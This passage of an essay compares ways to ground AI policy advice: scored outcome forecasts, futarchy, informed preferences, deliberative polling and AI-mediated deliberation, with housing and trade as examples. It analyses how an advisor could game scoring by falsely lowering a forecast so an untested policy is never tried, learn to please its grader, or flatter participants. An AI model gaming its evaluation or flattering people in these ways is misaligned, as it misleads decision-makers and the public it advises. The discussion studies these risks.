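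No gain in competence can justify an answer outside F. This rules out lying to people, even if the lie would lead to a better result. The system can always decline to answer, but Kazeev and Phan want it to do so only when F contains no useful answer.

Each part has its own test. Competence means understanding the world well enough to solve the user's problem. Evaluators test it by choosing a measure of success before the system answers, such as the patient's health for a medical recommendation, and later checking what happened. Accuracy includes calibration, so events the system gives a 70% chance should happen about 70% of the time. Honesty means saying nothing that is false or misleading according to the system's own internal probabilities. Evaluators can test this by rewording a question to suggest a preferred answer and checking whether the system's stated confidence shifts. Lawfulness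 mainly rules out helping with acts such as bribery and fabricating evidence, and does not require the system to carry out every legal request.

Kazeev and Phan argue that an outcome, unlike a rater, "cannot be flattered". An advisor can win over a rater with a confident tone or a welcome conclusion, but neither will change how many homes a city builds. They accept that a system might exploit the gap between an outcome and its measurement, but argue that this gap is narrower than the one between approval and good advice. That seems right when the measure is close to what people care about, but the measure in the British probation reform, the share of offenders who reoffended, was not close enough.

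They also want a system to adapt its language and its assumptions about local law to the user. When values such as economic growth and conservation conflict, it should adapt its recommendations too, and present the range of reasonable views. This applies only if no external test shows one side to be right and both can be pursued accurately, honestly and lawfully. In the rent example, it coversthe value of a secure tenancy but not the cap's effect on the supply of homes.

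### Scoring the forecasts

Suppose the city council wants advice on rents from such a system. The council first decides which results matter, perhaps the average rent on new lettings and the number of households forced to move within five years. The advisor then gives probabilities for these results under each policy. The council chooses a policy, and five years later its statisticians compare the forecasts with what happened.

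The comparison needs a scoring rule, a formula that turns a forecast and a result into a number. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule proper if a forecaster can expect no better score from any other forecast than from reporting what they really believe. If S(P, Q) is the expected score for reporting the probabilities P while believing Q, and higher scores are better, a rule is proper when

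S(Q, Q) ≥ S(P, Q) for all P and Q.

It is strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when P = Q, so that any false report lowers the expected score.

The best-known example is the Brier score for yes-or-no questions, which is (Y − q)². Here q is the forecast probability, and Y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A lower Brier score is better. If the forecaster believes the probability is p, the expected score is

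p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The forecaster can't change the last term, and the first is smallest when q equals p, so honesty is the best strategy.

Suppose the advisor believes there is a 70% chance that a rent cap will reduce the number of rental homes. The table shows its expected score for each of four possible reports. The table also shows the absolute error, |Y − q|, which *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026), a set of teaching notes, lists as another way to score such forecasts.

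| Reported probability | Expected Brier score | Expected absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 90% | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Under the Brier score, the advisor does best by reporting 70%. Under absolute error, it does best by claiming to be certain, so a developer who picked that rule would train the advisor to exaggerate its confidence. Forecasting websites already use proper rules. Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses a logarithmic score, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025). Gneiting and Raftery warn that scores are directly comparable only when forecasters have answered the same questions, since an advisor that sticks to predictable policies will look better than one that takes on hard cases.

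Proper scoring can fail to reward honesty when the forecast itself determines which policy gets tried. Suppose the advisor believes that new building has a 60% chance of lowering rents and the cap a 10% chance, and the council always adopts the policy with the higher forecast. If the advisor is honest, the council builds and the advisor's expected Brier score is 0.24 (lower is better). If it falsely gives building a 5% chance and honestly gives the cap 10%, the council adopts the cap and the advisor's expected score improves to 0.09. Nobody discovers the lie, because the council never tries building.

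Economists and computer scientists have studied this problem in decision markets, which use bets to choose between actions. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) describes a result by Othman and Sandholm in which a fully informed trader with no stake in the decision can profit by causing the worse option to win. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) gives one remedy, which is to make the decision partly random. The best-looking option can be very likely to win, but every option needs some chance, and the scoring has to give extra weight to results from unlikely choices. A council would then occasionally have to adopt a housing policy it expected to be worse. It would be easier to score the advisor on policies it had no part in choosing, such as those of other cities.

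When results take too long to arrive or can't be observed, as is often the case, Kazeev and Phan would use proxies, which are measures that tend to move with the outcome. For housing, a council might count building permits in the first year and completed homes in the third. Permits are quick to count, but a developer can hold one for years without building anything, so an advisor trained on permits might recommend policies that increase permits without adding homes. Kazeev and Phan would also grade the advisor's reasoning by checking whether it gathered the right facts and changed its forecast when new evidence came in. Someone has to do that grading, which brings back some of the risk that the advisor learns to please its grader.

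The legal scholar Michael Abramowicz has suggested another way to handle results that are hard to measure, called predictocracy. Forecasters would predict how later decision-makers will judge a policy once they have seen its effects. According to *Futarchy vs. Predictocracy*, this would allow judgement on "issues that elude easy measurement". The target would again be people's approval, but given in hindsight.

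### Futarchy: voting on values and betting on beliefs

The economist Robin Hanson designed futarchy, a system of government based on expected outcomes. As he explains in *Futarchy*, elected representatives would define a measure of national welfare, and people would bet on which policies would raise it. A proposal would become law if the betting clearly showed that it would increase expected welfare. The measure could be GDP or something broader that includes health, leisure, inequality and the environment.

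The system needs two forecasts for every proposal, one for welfare if it passes and one for welfare if it fails. Hanson gets them from bets that are called off and refunded if their condition isn't met. Suppose a city measures welfare on an index from 0 to 100 and is considering whether to allow more building. One contract pays £1 for each point on the index in five years' time if the city approves the building, and another pays on the same terms if the city rejects it. If the first trades at £58 and the second at £55, traders expect the index to be three points higher with the building, so it goes ahead.

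Hanson prefers betting markets to a panel of experts because experts with power might use it for their own benefit, and might not stay experts for long. In a market, anyone who knows better can make money by correcting the price, while people who are wrong lose money and eventually stop betting. He points out that betting markets have predicted US elections better than opinion polls, and Hewlett-Packard's printer sales better than the company's official forecasts. These are good results, but the effects of a policy are harder to predict.

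The main objection to futarchy, which the blogger Dynomight makes in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, is that a conditional price gives the probability of a result if people learn that a policy passed, P(A | B), while a government needs the probability if it makes the policy pass, P(A | do(B)). Suppose traders think the council will approve new building only if its private figures show a boom coming. The contract that pays if building goes ahead will then trade at a high price because of the boom, even if the building itself achieves nothing.

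Giving the market control of the decision does not always help. Dynomight imagines a market whose prices determine which of two coins is flipped. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. The coin with the higher price is flipped, bets on it pay $1 if it lands heads, and all bets on the other coin are refunded. Coin A is slightly more likely to land heads, but traders should pay more for coin B if they expect people to find out which kind it is before the market closes. Its price will then rise if it always lands heads, so they will win, and fall if it always lands tails, so they will get their money back.

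A user of the betting site Manifold ran this market, and traders bid coin B up to 90%, according to *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*. The same article adds that if savings accounts pay 4% a year, few people will tie up money for years in a bet that may be called off.

In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson accepts that prices mislead in such cases. He says the problem arises when new information arrives after traders set a price but before someone makes the decision. He proposes letting people with inside knowledge trade, announcing the timing of a decision just before making it, and opening a new market at each possible decision point with "wait" as one of the options. He also notes that making decisions at random solves the problem. Dynomight argues that changing the payout formula alone cannot make traders always bid what they believe, but still wants more conditional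 markets, as long as people treat them as one piece of evidence among others.

Hanson's answer works if the government decides as soon as the market closes and knows nothing that traders don't. A company deciding whether to replace its chief executive might come close to meeting these conditions, but a housing law takes months to pass, and ministers learn things in that time that they cannot share.

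An AI advisor can make the same mistake even though it does not depend on refunded bets. If it learns from records of cities that chose to build, it may credit construction with growth that would have happened anyway. It has to forecast what would happen if this city adopted the policy, which requires experiments or careful comparisons as well as many past cases.

### Who chooses the outcomes

Even with perfect forecasts, an advisor would still have to decide which results to aim for. Blinder argues that economists usually judge a policy by its long-run effects and neglect both fairness and the harm done during the transition. Free trade may leave a country richer once everyone has adjusted, but in the meantime people lose their jobs and whole communities decline.

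The choice of time horizon alone can reverse a recommendation. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a trade reform costs the average household £300 a year for five years and gives it £200 a year after that. The household is £500 worse off after ten years but £1,500 better off after 20. An advisor that looks ten years ahead will therefore reject the reform, while one that looks 20 years ahead will recommend it, even though they agree on every fact. Older workers may have good reason to prefer the shorter horizon.

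Kazeev and Phan reply that their proposal leaves this choice to the user, whose goal determines the measure. They say the advisor should treat disagreement about the goal as a legitimate conflict of values. They add that training on approval also involves value choices, because the system comes to reflect the preferences of whichever raters the developer paid.

Letting the user's goal decide works well when someone asks for help with their own business, but when the user is a government, it is less clear whose goal counts. If a minister picks the measure of success, the advisor serves the minister, who may want results before the next election. Using a formal process to pick the measure doesn't guarantee that many people have a say either. Some online organisations whose members vote on decisions have considered futarchy, and *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (2025)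 warns that a handful of people might set the values behind a decision even if the members approved it in a routine vote.

Hanson would let elected representatives define welfare, so the choice of goals would again depend on public endorsement. People judge goals more reliably than they predict a policy's effects. But voters who favor a policy could try to write it into the definition. In *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?* (2007), Hanson allows the definition to include actions that people consider good or bad in themselves. A majority that liked rent caps could therefore count having one as part of welfare, and the market's estimates would have to include it. He wants courts to strike down some changes to the definition and independent agencies to measure welfare, so part of the political argument would move to the courts.

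The objection has little force when one policy does better on every measure that people care about. In the first version of the rent example, building left every household better off than the cap did, so no choice of weights would have favoured the cap. Where the weights do matter, an advisor can report the point at which its recommendation changes. With secure tenancies included, that point was a value of about £1,540 a year for each household that wanted one. The advisor has to ask the tenants whether a secure tenancy is worth more or less than that to them.

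## The case for informing people first and then asking them

Supporters of informed endorsement want an advisor to explain the likely effects of each policy to the people it would affect, ask them which they prefer, and accept their answer. This corrects people's mistakes about what a policy will do while letting them decide according to their own values.

Each household can decide how much a secure tenancy matters to it when it votes, so the advisor does not have to estimate that value. People who disagree with the forecast can also say so before anyone acts on it. About half of respondents in the Collective Intelligence Project's survey wanted this kind of help from AI.

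An informed vote still doesn't measure how much each household has at stake. It is also hard to arrange, because most people will never study housing policy. An advisor must either inform a smaller group or estimate what people would say if they knew more. Philosophers have argued for more than a century about whether such estimates make sense.

### Informed preferences as a theory of welfare

In an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, someone wants to drink a glass of petrol because they mistake it for gin. If a person's good is getting what they want, drinking it would benefit them. The usual way to avoid this conclusion is to ask what the person would want if they knew the facts. A LessWrong post co-written by crazy88 traces this idea back at least to the philosopher Henry Sidgwick. In 1874, Sidgwick considered defining a person's future good as what they would now want if they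 accurately foresaw the consequences of all their options.

In 1979, the philosopher Richard Brandt asked which desires would survive repeated and vivid exposure to the relevant facts, a process he called cognitive psychotherapy. The economist John Harsanyi appealed to the preferences people would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest care, and were in a suitable state of mind. He also excluded antisocial preferences such as envy and malice. This exclusion is a value judgement, so an advisor that adopted it would be doing more than correcting mistakes.

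A fully informed person has different needs from an ordinary one, however. As crazy88's post points out, someone who wants to see a film should look up when it starts, but their fully informed self would have no wish to, because they would already know. In 1986 the philosopher Peter Railton therefore asked what a person's informed self would want the actual person to want. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, restates Railton's definition roughly as follows:

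x is good for me if and only if my fully informed self, while contemplating my situation, would want me to want x.

In the rent example, a tenant who knew the future would know whether her landlord was going to sell, so she might not need a secure tenancy. But she could still recommend one to her actual self, who doesn't know what the landlord will do.

Informed endorsement, as the formula for I defines it, requires much less than full information. People don't have to know the future, because the best forecast contains only probabilities.

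### Coherent extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed a similar idea as the goal for a superintelligent AI. He imagines that Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. In Yudkowsky's terms, Fred's volition is for box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was.

The coherent extrapolated volition of humanity is what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and "had grown up farther together". The AI would act on these wishes only where people's wishes agreed strongly enough. Some of these changes go well beyond correcting factual beliefs. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow it. Yudkowsky would leave the killing out of Fred's extrapolated volition,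 even though Fred may have all his facts right.

In a comment on crazy88's post, Yudkowsky describes the basic calculation. The AI builds a model of how a person makes decisions and separates the person's values from their beliefs. It then substitutes its own more accurate beliefs for the person's and runs the model again. The formula for I makes the same substitution. Yudkowsky concedes that an accurate model of a real person would be messy, and that extracting coherent values from it would be hard.

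He uses "distance" to describe how far such a calculation departs from what people currently think. The distance is short if a person would readily agree once someone explained the conclusion, medium if they would need extended education and argument, and long if they would find it incomprehensible. Telling tenants that a rent cap would reduce the number of rental homes is a short-distance correction. Predicting that homeowners would come to love high-rise neighbourhoods after years of study is at least medium-distance. Where people's extrapolated wishes are unpredictable or inconsistent, the AI should leave the question open.

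Coherence also differs from a majority vote, because a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%. Extrapolated volition therefore takes some account of how much people care, which informed endorsement does not.

Yudkowsky warned people against extrapolating each other's wishes very far, because he thought they do it unreliably and are too inclined to interfere in other people's lives for their own good. If a friend named Fred says he has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it". Yudkowsky thought a superintelligent AI would need different precautions. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of his proposal, reserves it for an extremely advanced AI that its makers are extremely confident they can align. Policy advisors don't meet that description, so his rule for friends suits them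 better.

### Whether the informed self has any authority

The formula for I assumes that information changes what people expect but not what they value, though in practice it can change both. In Hands and Cities' *On the limits of idealized values*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist who learns that it would convert him too may regard it as brainwashing before he reads it, but would regard it as insight afterwards. It is unclear whether his fully informed self should be defined as someone who has read it. A housing briefing could raise the same problem on a smaller scale, since an interview with an evicted family and a chart of average rents may both be accurate yet influence readers' values differently.

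In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), the philosopher David Sobel argues that the whole approach is unworkable. According to crazy88's summary, Sobel claims that people can judge some lives only by living them, and that living one life may leave a person unable to judge another fairly. The best way around this might be to live each life in turn, forget it, and recover all the memories at the end. But someone who recovered them might go mad, or might judge each life quite differently than they did while living it. A person's informed selves at different times could also disagree. And an ideal self might find ordinary life so limited that it would advise the actual person to die.

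Connie Rosati, another philosopher, doubts that the idea of an informed self is coherent. In a review of her 1995 article, Norlin (1995) gives the example of choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of "resolute obtuseness". Someone who could fully appreciate both would have to be so adaptable that they had no personality of their own on which to base a preference. Rosati also asks why anyone should follow the informed self's advice. A person without empathy may not care what an empathetic version of themselves would want, just as someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order the dessert that a chocolate-loving self would recommend.

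Norlin replies that these arguments apply only to theories that require a person to know everything about their options, not to theories with a more modest requirement, such as knowing all that the person is capable of knowing. This reply works well for most policy advice. To judge a rent cap, a tenant needs to understand its likely effects on rents, supply and evictions, but doesn't need to have lived every life open to her. Some choices, such as whether to rebuild a neighbourhood where people have lived for decades, are closer to the cases that worry Sobel and Rosati.

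Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, answers Rosati by counting people's ideals about what kind of person to be among their present motives, so an informed self's advice could appeal to something the actual person already cares about. Crazy88's post offers another reply, based on a proposal by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which an AI would simulate many versions of a person, each of which had developed differently, and let them vote and trade with one another. This would give the versions a way to settle disagreements, and no one would need to live several lives and forget them, but ideal selves could still look down on ordinary ones.

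In *Too many cooks* (2022), Horne accepts that each person has many possible ideal selves. He imagines an environmentalist who could become a marine biologist or an eco-terrorist, each of whom would be appalled by the other. He would let the actual person choose which ideal self to trust. Carlsmith similarly concludes that hypothetical selves have authority over people only if people grant it to them. If Horne and Carlsmith are right, an advisor has to put the case for a policy to real people and let them decide whether to accept it, rather than settle the question by announcing what the informed public would want.

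Shemmer considers requiring an informed self to justify its advice to the actual person, or to someone that person has good reason to trust. It could tell someone not to drink the petrol, because they already want to stay alive. But it could not tell someone who has only eaten chocolate ice cream to want vanilla just because it has tried both and prefers vanilla. Shemmer thinks this limit clashes with ordinary ideas about well-being, since vanilla may well be good for the person. For a public advisor, though, the limit seems to be an advantage. The advisor could explain that a rent cap would leave tenants with fewer homes to choose from, but could not count people as supporters of a tower block on the grounds that they would grow to like it.

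David Enoch has asked why anyone who thinks desires determine what is good should want to improve those desires. Repairing a watch makes sense because the time does not depend on the watch. If the watch determined the time, it could never be wrong. Sobel, although he criticized full information in 1994, replies in *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009) that the purpose is to give people an accurate idea of what they are choosing. He compares it to a careful test of someone's favourite ice cream, in which the person's palate is cleaned between flavours and the order of tasting varies. Pollsters can similarly vary which side presents its case first. If people's answers depend on the order, the pollsters have not found one consistent informed opinion.

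### Deliberative polling

The American political scientist James Fishkin proposed deliberative polling in 1988 to find out what a public would think if it had a good chance to consider an issue. Organisers survey a random sample of the population and invite the respondents to a meeting, which often lasts a weekend. Participants receive a briefing on the options and the main arguments for and against each one. An advisory group that includes people from opposing sides checks the briefing for balance.

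At the meeting, participants discuss the issue in small groups. Moderators keep the conversation going, stop anyone from dominating it, and keep their own opinions to themselves. Each group agrees on questions and puts them to a panel of experts or politicians who disagree with one another. At the end, participants privately answer the original survey questions again. They do not have to reach a consensus, so someone still in the minority can say so without arguing with the rest of the group.

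The organisers, the advisory group and the experts control most of the information participants receive, though participants can ask about what the briefing left out. Presenting that information in a balanced way is difficult. If 95 out of 100 housing economists expect a cap to raise what tenants pay, a panel with one economist from each side will make the evidence look evenly divided. If the panel matches the 95 to 5 split, supporters of the cap may feel that the organisers have already decided the question. One solution is to invite both sides and tell participants how many experts hold each view.

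Real people give the final answer, but they are only a sample. With 400 participants, the usual margin of error is about five percentage points either way, not counting any bias from people who declined to attend. The rest of the city has not heard the evidence, so a council that acts on the second poll may face voters who still want the cap.

Fishkin's trilemma, as Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, is that it is hard to give everyone an equal voice, include as many people as possible, and have them think carefully, all at the same time. A mass vote achieves equality and inclusion, while a deliberative poll achieves equality and careful thought. Deliberative polls stay small partly because of their cost. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) note in *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* that trained facilitators,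 careful sampling, venues and payments limit even well-funded polls to a few hundred people. They argue that AI could do much of the summarising and moderating, so that each extra participant would cost little.

### Simulating an informed public

A cheaper method needs only an ordinary survey. It compares people who are otherwise alike but differ in how much they know about politics. In the 1990s the political scientists Larry Bartels and Scott Althaus used it to estimate how Americans would vote, or what policies they would favour, if they knew more.

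The survey must record each person's opinion, political knowledge, and characteristics such as age, income, education and race. The analyst fits a regression, an equation that predicts opinion from knowledge, these characteristics, and interactions between the two. The interactions let knowledge affect, say, rich and poor people differently. The analyst then sets everyone's knowledge score to the maximum, leaves their other characteristics as they are, and averages the predictions.

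Here is a small invented case. Let K be a person's score on a knowledge test, from 0 to 1, and let T be 1 for tenants and 0 for homeowners. Suppose that the fitted equation for the probability of supporting new building is

P(support) = 0.40 + 0.10K − 0.20T + 0.50(K × T).

Real studies usually use a curve that keeps probabilities between 0 and 1, but a straight line makes the arithmetic easier. The equation reduces to 0.40 + 0.10K for owners and 0.20 + 0.60K for tenants.

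| | Share of population | Average score | Support now | Predicted support at K = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owners | 50% | 0.6 | 46% | 50% |
| Tenants | 50% | 0.4 | 44% | 80% |
| Everyone | 100% | 0.5 | 45% | 65% |

The simulation raises support from 45% to 65%. If a poll included only the people with perfect scores, and four-fifths of them were owners, support for building would be 56% (0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 80). The simulation avoids overrepresenting owners because it weights tenants by their share of the population.

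Its main weakness is confounding, which occurs when something the survey did not measure affects both knowledge and opinion. Suppose that 80% of tenants who trust property developers support building, compared with 20% of those who don't, regardless of how much they know about housing. Suppose also that the share who trust developers rises steadily from none at K = 0 to all at K = 1. Support among tenants will then be 0.20 + 0.60K, as in the fitted equation, but teaching them about housing would not change their opinions. An analyst can adjust for trust only if the survey asked about it. People who already favour building may also read more about it, so their opinion may explain their knowledge.

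The measure of knowledge can also be misleading. Bartels used interviewers' ratings of how well informed people seemed, while Althaus relied mainly on factual questions about politics. A person may be able to answer such questions, for example by naming the leader of the Senate, without knowing how landlords respond to a rent cap.

Nobody receives information in this design. The analyst decides what counts as being informed, and a model gives the final answer. Fred never hears the argument, so he has no chance to say that he still disagrees. Enríquez and colleagues hold that "AI should inform and enable choices, not make them", and a government that treated a simulation as the public's decision would violate that principle. The government could reasonably use a simulation to find topics on which ignorance seems to matter, and then run a deliberative poll on those.

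Some companies now sell a newer kind of simulation, in which language models play members of an audience. Hausladen, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues (2026) warn in *Beyond the Townhall* that such audiences have not been shown to match the full range of preferences real people express.

### An AI dialogue partner between the briefing and the vote

Hausladen and colleagues tested a design in which people read or watch a shared briefing, discuss it with an AI system, and then vote. They argue that a chatbot should not replace the briefing, because people often don't know what they have failed to understand and so cannot ask about it. But a briefing has to be short and cannot answer everyone's questions. One participant, for example, wanted to know whether the city's new trees would take root.

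The experiment had 200 paid online participants, most of them in the UK, who played residents of a fictional city voting on a street redesign. The plan, adapted from a real one in Lausanne, Switzerland, removed parking spaces and added bike lanes, benches and greenery. All participants received the same facts on six topics, but about half got them as text and pictures and the rest as narrated 360-degree video. Everyone then wrote down what they remembered, talked to two AI characters, and voted. Flo answered questions from a pack of facts that drew on Lausanne's planning documents, and had instructions to point out gaps in the pack. Gustavo asked about trade-offs and encouraged people to consider other points of view.

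Both conversations were optional, but almost nobody skipped them. Participants wrote an average of 4.7 messages to Flo and 7.8 to Gustavo. Three-quarters of their questions to Flo about the six topics went beyond the briefing, which suggests that most people were not just using it to look up figures they had forgotten.

Like the official documents it imitated, the briefing left out the project's cost and construction time. The researchers put both in Flo's fact pack because people in pilot tests had asked about them. In the experiment, 36% of participants asked about the cost and 15% about the timetable. Participants who didn't ask voted without those answers. A city could run a trial like this to find such gaps and fix the briefing before the real vote.

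Presentation affected people's feedback even when the facts were identical. Of those who watched the video, 68% gave the city positive feedback, compared with 53% of those who read the text. Their votes hardly differed, with 97% and 95% in favour, but support was so high that there was little room for a difference. All participants had access to both characters, so the experiment cannot show whether talking to an AI system changed anyone's vote. Participants also had no stake in the street, whereas newspaper readers' comments on the real Lausanne project were mostly hostile.

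Sycophancy is a particular danger in this design. Eight participants complained, unprompted, that the characters flattered them or agreed too readily, and most of these complaints were about Gustavo. Others thought the AI was trying to sell them the project. If a tenant says that the cap will cut her rent and the AI praises her insight, she may leave the conversation more mistaken than before. Hausladen and colleagues recommend tuning such systems to challenge people's views. That may not be enough for everyone, since Gustavo failed to sway four participants who firmly opposed the project.

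Whoever writes the briefing, the fact pack and the AI's instructions controls the information. Here the researchers wrote them, but in a real consultation it would probably be the city, which often wants the project to go ahead. The AI system also selects what to emphasise in each conversation, and no opposing expert is present to object. A city could reduce this risk by publishing the instructions and fact pack, and by letting opponents of the project write part of the pack. The final answer comes from real people, and this design, unlike a deliberative poll, could reach every voter who wanted to take part.

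### AI that drafts group statements

People who have heard the same evidence may still want different things, and a mediator can look for a position that most of them would accept. Researchers at Google DeepMind built the Habermas Machine to do this in writing. In the procedure Tessler and colleagues describe, a small group spends about 15 minutes on each question.

Each person first writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model uses these opinions to draft possible group statements, perhaps 32. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts. The system combines the predicted rankings using election rules and shows the group one or more leading drafts. Participants rank these themselves and write criticisms of the winner. The system produces revised statements in the same way, and participants rank those too. Finally,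 they choose between the original winner and the revised one.

Suppose that five residents are discussing rents and that the system has three drafts. One supports the cap, one supports new building, and one supports new building with secure tenancies. The second model predicts these rankings:

| Number of residents | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Cap | Building with secure tenancies | Building |
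| 2 | Building | Building with secure tenancies | Cap |
| 1 | Building with secure tenancies | Building | Cap |

Only one of the five residents ranks building with secure tenancies first, so this compromise would come last if the system counted only first choices. But three residents prefer it to the cap, and three prefer it to building alone. The Schulze method, an election rule that the Habermas Machine can use, always selects an option that beats every other in such one-to-one comparisons, so the group sees this draft.

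In the experiments, participants endorsed the machine's statements more than those of human mediators, and the machine wrote its statements in seconds rather than minutes. When the researchers removed parts of the system, they found that the simulated election contributed most to the higher endorsement. The first statements weighted majority and minority views in proportion to their numbers, but the revised statements gave minority views more than proportional weight. Designers can choose a different balance by changing how the system combines the rankings. An earlier version used scores instead of rankings and included a setting that considered only the most dissatisfied person. With scores, however, people can gain influence by exaggerating how strongly they feel.

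The models select the drafts that participants choose among. They work from the participants' opinions and criticisms and have no separate source of facts about the policy. If all five residents wrongly believe that a cap would increase the supply of homes, the statement may well repeat the mistake, and they may endorse it. Tessler and colleagues suggest that AI could also help participants find trustworthy information. A city that wanted informed endorsement would need to provide this help before people wrote their opinions. It would then have to ask them privately whether they preferred the agreed statement to the other policies on offer, since people may accept a compromise as a fair summary of the group's views without wanting the city to adopt it.

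## What the public gets wrong about economic policy

The more often people are wrong about what policies do, the more it matters whether an advisor follows their current approval, acts on the best forecast, or informs them first. Researchers have measured such mistakes closely in economics. They study folk-economic beliefs, which are common beliefs about how the economy works among people with no training in economics. These beliefs can be true, so a difference between poll results and a textbook does not prove that the public is wrong.

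### Housing supply

*The Folk Economics of Housing* (Elmendorf, Nall and Oklobdzija, 2025) reports three online surveys of adults in American cities and suburbs, from March 2022, August 2022 and May 2023. Half the respondents owned their homes and half rented. About 85% of renters and more than 55% of owners wanted housing in their city to become cheaper.

The researchers asked respondents to imagine a building boom that left their region with 10% more homes in five years than it would otherwise have had, and to predict what would happen to the prices and rents of existing homes. They also asked similar questions about other markets. The table uses figures from Elmendorf, Nall and Oklobdzija's *Online Appendix for “The Folk Economics of Housing”* (2025), and its ranges span the results of the different surveys.

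| Change | Effect that economists expect | Respondents who predicted it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% more homes in the region | Lower prices and rents | 27–39% |
| More people train as plumbers | Lower wages for other plumbers | 48–50% |
| Free trade agreements | Lower consumer prices | 49–51% |
| Better fertiliser | Lower grain prices | 58–60% |
| Shortage of new cars | Higher used-car prices | 86–87% |

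On housing, between 35% and 52% of respondents expected prices or rents to rise, and the rest expected no change. Owners and renters gave similar answers, so owners do not seem to hold this view because it suits them. The pattern also held when the researchers simplified the question or attributed the building boom to better technology instead of a change in the law. An earlier draft of the article, *Folk Economics and the Persistence of Political Opposition to New Housing* (Nall, Elmendorf and Oklobdzija, 2024), found that education, comfort with numbers and zero-sum thinking (the belief that one person's gain is another's loss) correlated only weakly with the answers (about 0.2 or less).

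The result for cars shows that people can understand how supply in one market affects prices in another. But the surveys were done soon after a real shortage of new cars pushed up used-car prices by 45%. Elmendorf thinks respondents remembered that shortage without drawing a general lesson from it. Hardly anyone has lived through a comparable jump in housing supply, because the American housing stock grew by only about 0.7% a year between 2008 and 2023.

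The economists' prediction applies to whole regions. In Grossmann's interview *Can housing policy overcome lousy folk economic thinking?* (2026), Elmendorf explains that people can easily move between neighbourhoods, so extra homes in one small area should barely change prices there unless they make it a better or worse place to live. A tenant who says that a new tower won't lower the rent on her street may be right. The evidence that new homes lower rents is much stronger for a whole city or region. Elmendorf and colleagues cite German research in which a 1% increase in the number of homes built each year lowered a city's average rents by 0.2%.

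### How firmly people hold these beliefs

About a third of the people who took one survey also took the next. Only 40% of them gave the same answer about housing supply both times, while random guessing among the three possible answers would produce 33%. Between 75% and 85% gave the same answer about their political party, their ideology and whether they had voted locally. Some of the inconsistency on housing came from changes in the question's wording, so in the third survey the researchers asked some respondents a nearly identical housing question twice. Of these respondents, 64% were consistent on housing, compared with an average of 77% on the other markets.

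Elmendorf and colleagues call these answers "non-attitudes", meaning opinions that people make up on the spot. That seems a little too strong, since 64% is almost twice what guessing would produce. Respondents did not see themselves as guessing, either. On most questions, only about one in ten chose "don't know" when the researchers offered it. In the third survey, 60% to 70% of the confident respondents expected prices or rents to rise, compared with about 40% of the less confident ones.

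If people were only guessing, their errors should roughly cancel out. They nearly did in August 2022, when about as many respondents expected a fall as a rise. In the other two surveys, the share expecting a rise was 12 to 25 percentage points larger than the share expecting a fall. These results partly support Caplan's claim that voters tend to err in the same direction, but they don't show the settled conviction he describes.

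People's views about who is to blame are much more stable. Respondents could pick up to three of eleven groups as responsible for high housing costs, and they most often chose developers and landlords. Those who blamed these groups in one survey tended to do so again in the next. People also favour policies that fit this diagnosis. In a related study by the same researchers, more than 85% supported rent control, and a similar share supported limits on Wall Street's ownership of homes. Measures to allow more market-rate building drew the least support.

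The same study measured how much people cared by asking them to choose between two invented political platforms, each with three policies. Of the 39 policies tested, rent control had one of the largest effects on their choices, close to those of abortion and the minimum wage, while allowing more building had little effect. An advisor that relied on public approval would therefore get a strong signal about rent control but a weak, unstable one about building.

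Mistaken predictions may not drive these preferences. Even among people who wanted or stood to gain from cheaper housing, the correlation between expecting new supply to lower prices and supporting more building was only about 0 to 0.2. In the invented city, by contrast, each household's vote followed directly from its forecast. Real voters may support a rent cap because they distrust landlords, without having thought much about the supply of homes. Some experiments suggest they might still change their minds if someone explained how a cap affects supply.

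### Trade and tariffs

About half of Elmendorf and colleagues' respondents knew that free trade agreements tend to lower consumer prices, and a little under a quarter thought they raise them. *Perceptions, Mindsets and Beliefs Shaping Policy views* (Stantcheva, 2024), a lecture drawing on several large surveys, reports a similar split over whether trade has made goods in the United States cheaper. But Stantcheva's respondents generally understood that trade can make an economy more efficient while hurting low- and middle-income workers. On average, reminding respondents of possible job losses reduced their support for open trade, while reminding them of their gains as consumers had no significant effect.

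Those worries about jobs have some basis. Economists expected workers who lost their jobs to foreign competition to move to places with more work, but later studies found that fewer moved than expected. A voter who feared lasting damage to a factory town could have been closer to the truth than an economist who assumed people would leave.

Schaefer and Davidson's *What Do Americans Believe About Food Tariffs?* (2026) surveyed 1,170 American grocery shoppers in August 2025. Respondents rated statements about tariffs on imported food from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), with 3 as neutral. On average, they doubted that tariffs protect jobs (2.47) and disagreed that consumers should pay higher prices to support domestic industry (2.42). They were closer to neutral on whether paying more for American goods is worth it for the economy (2.73) and whether tariffs are an effective answer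 to unfair trade (3.04).

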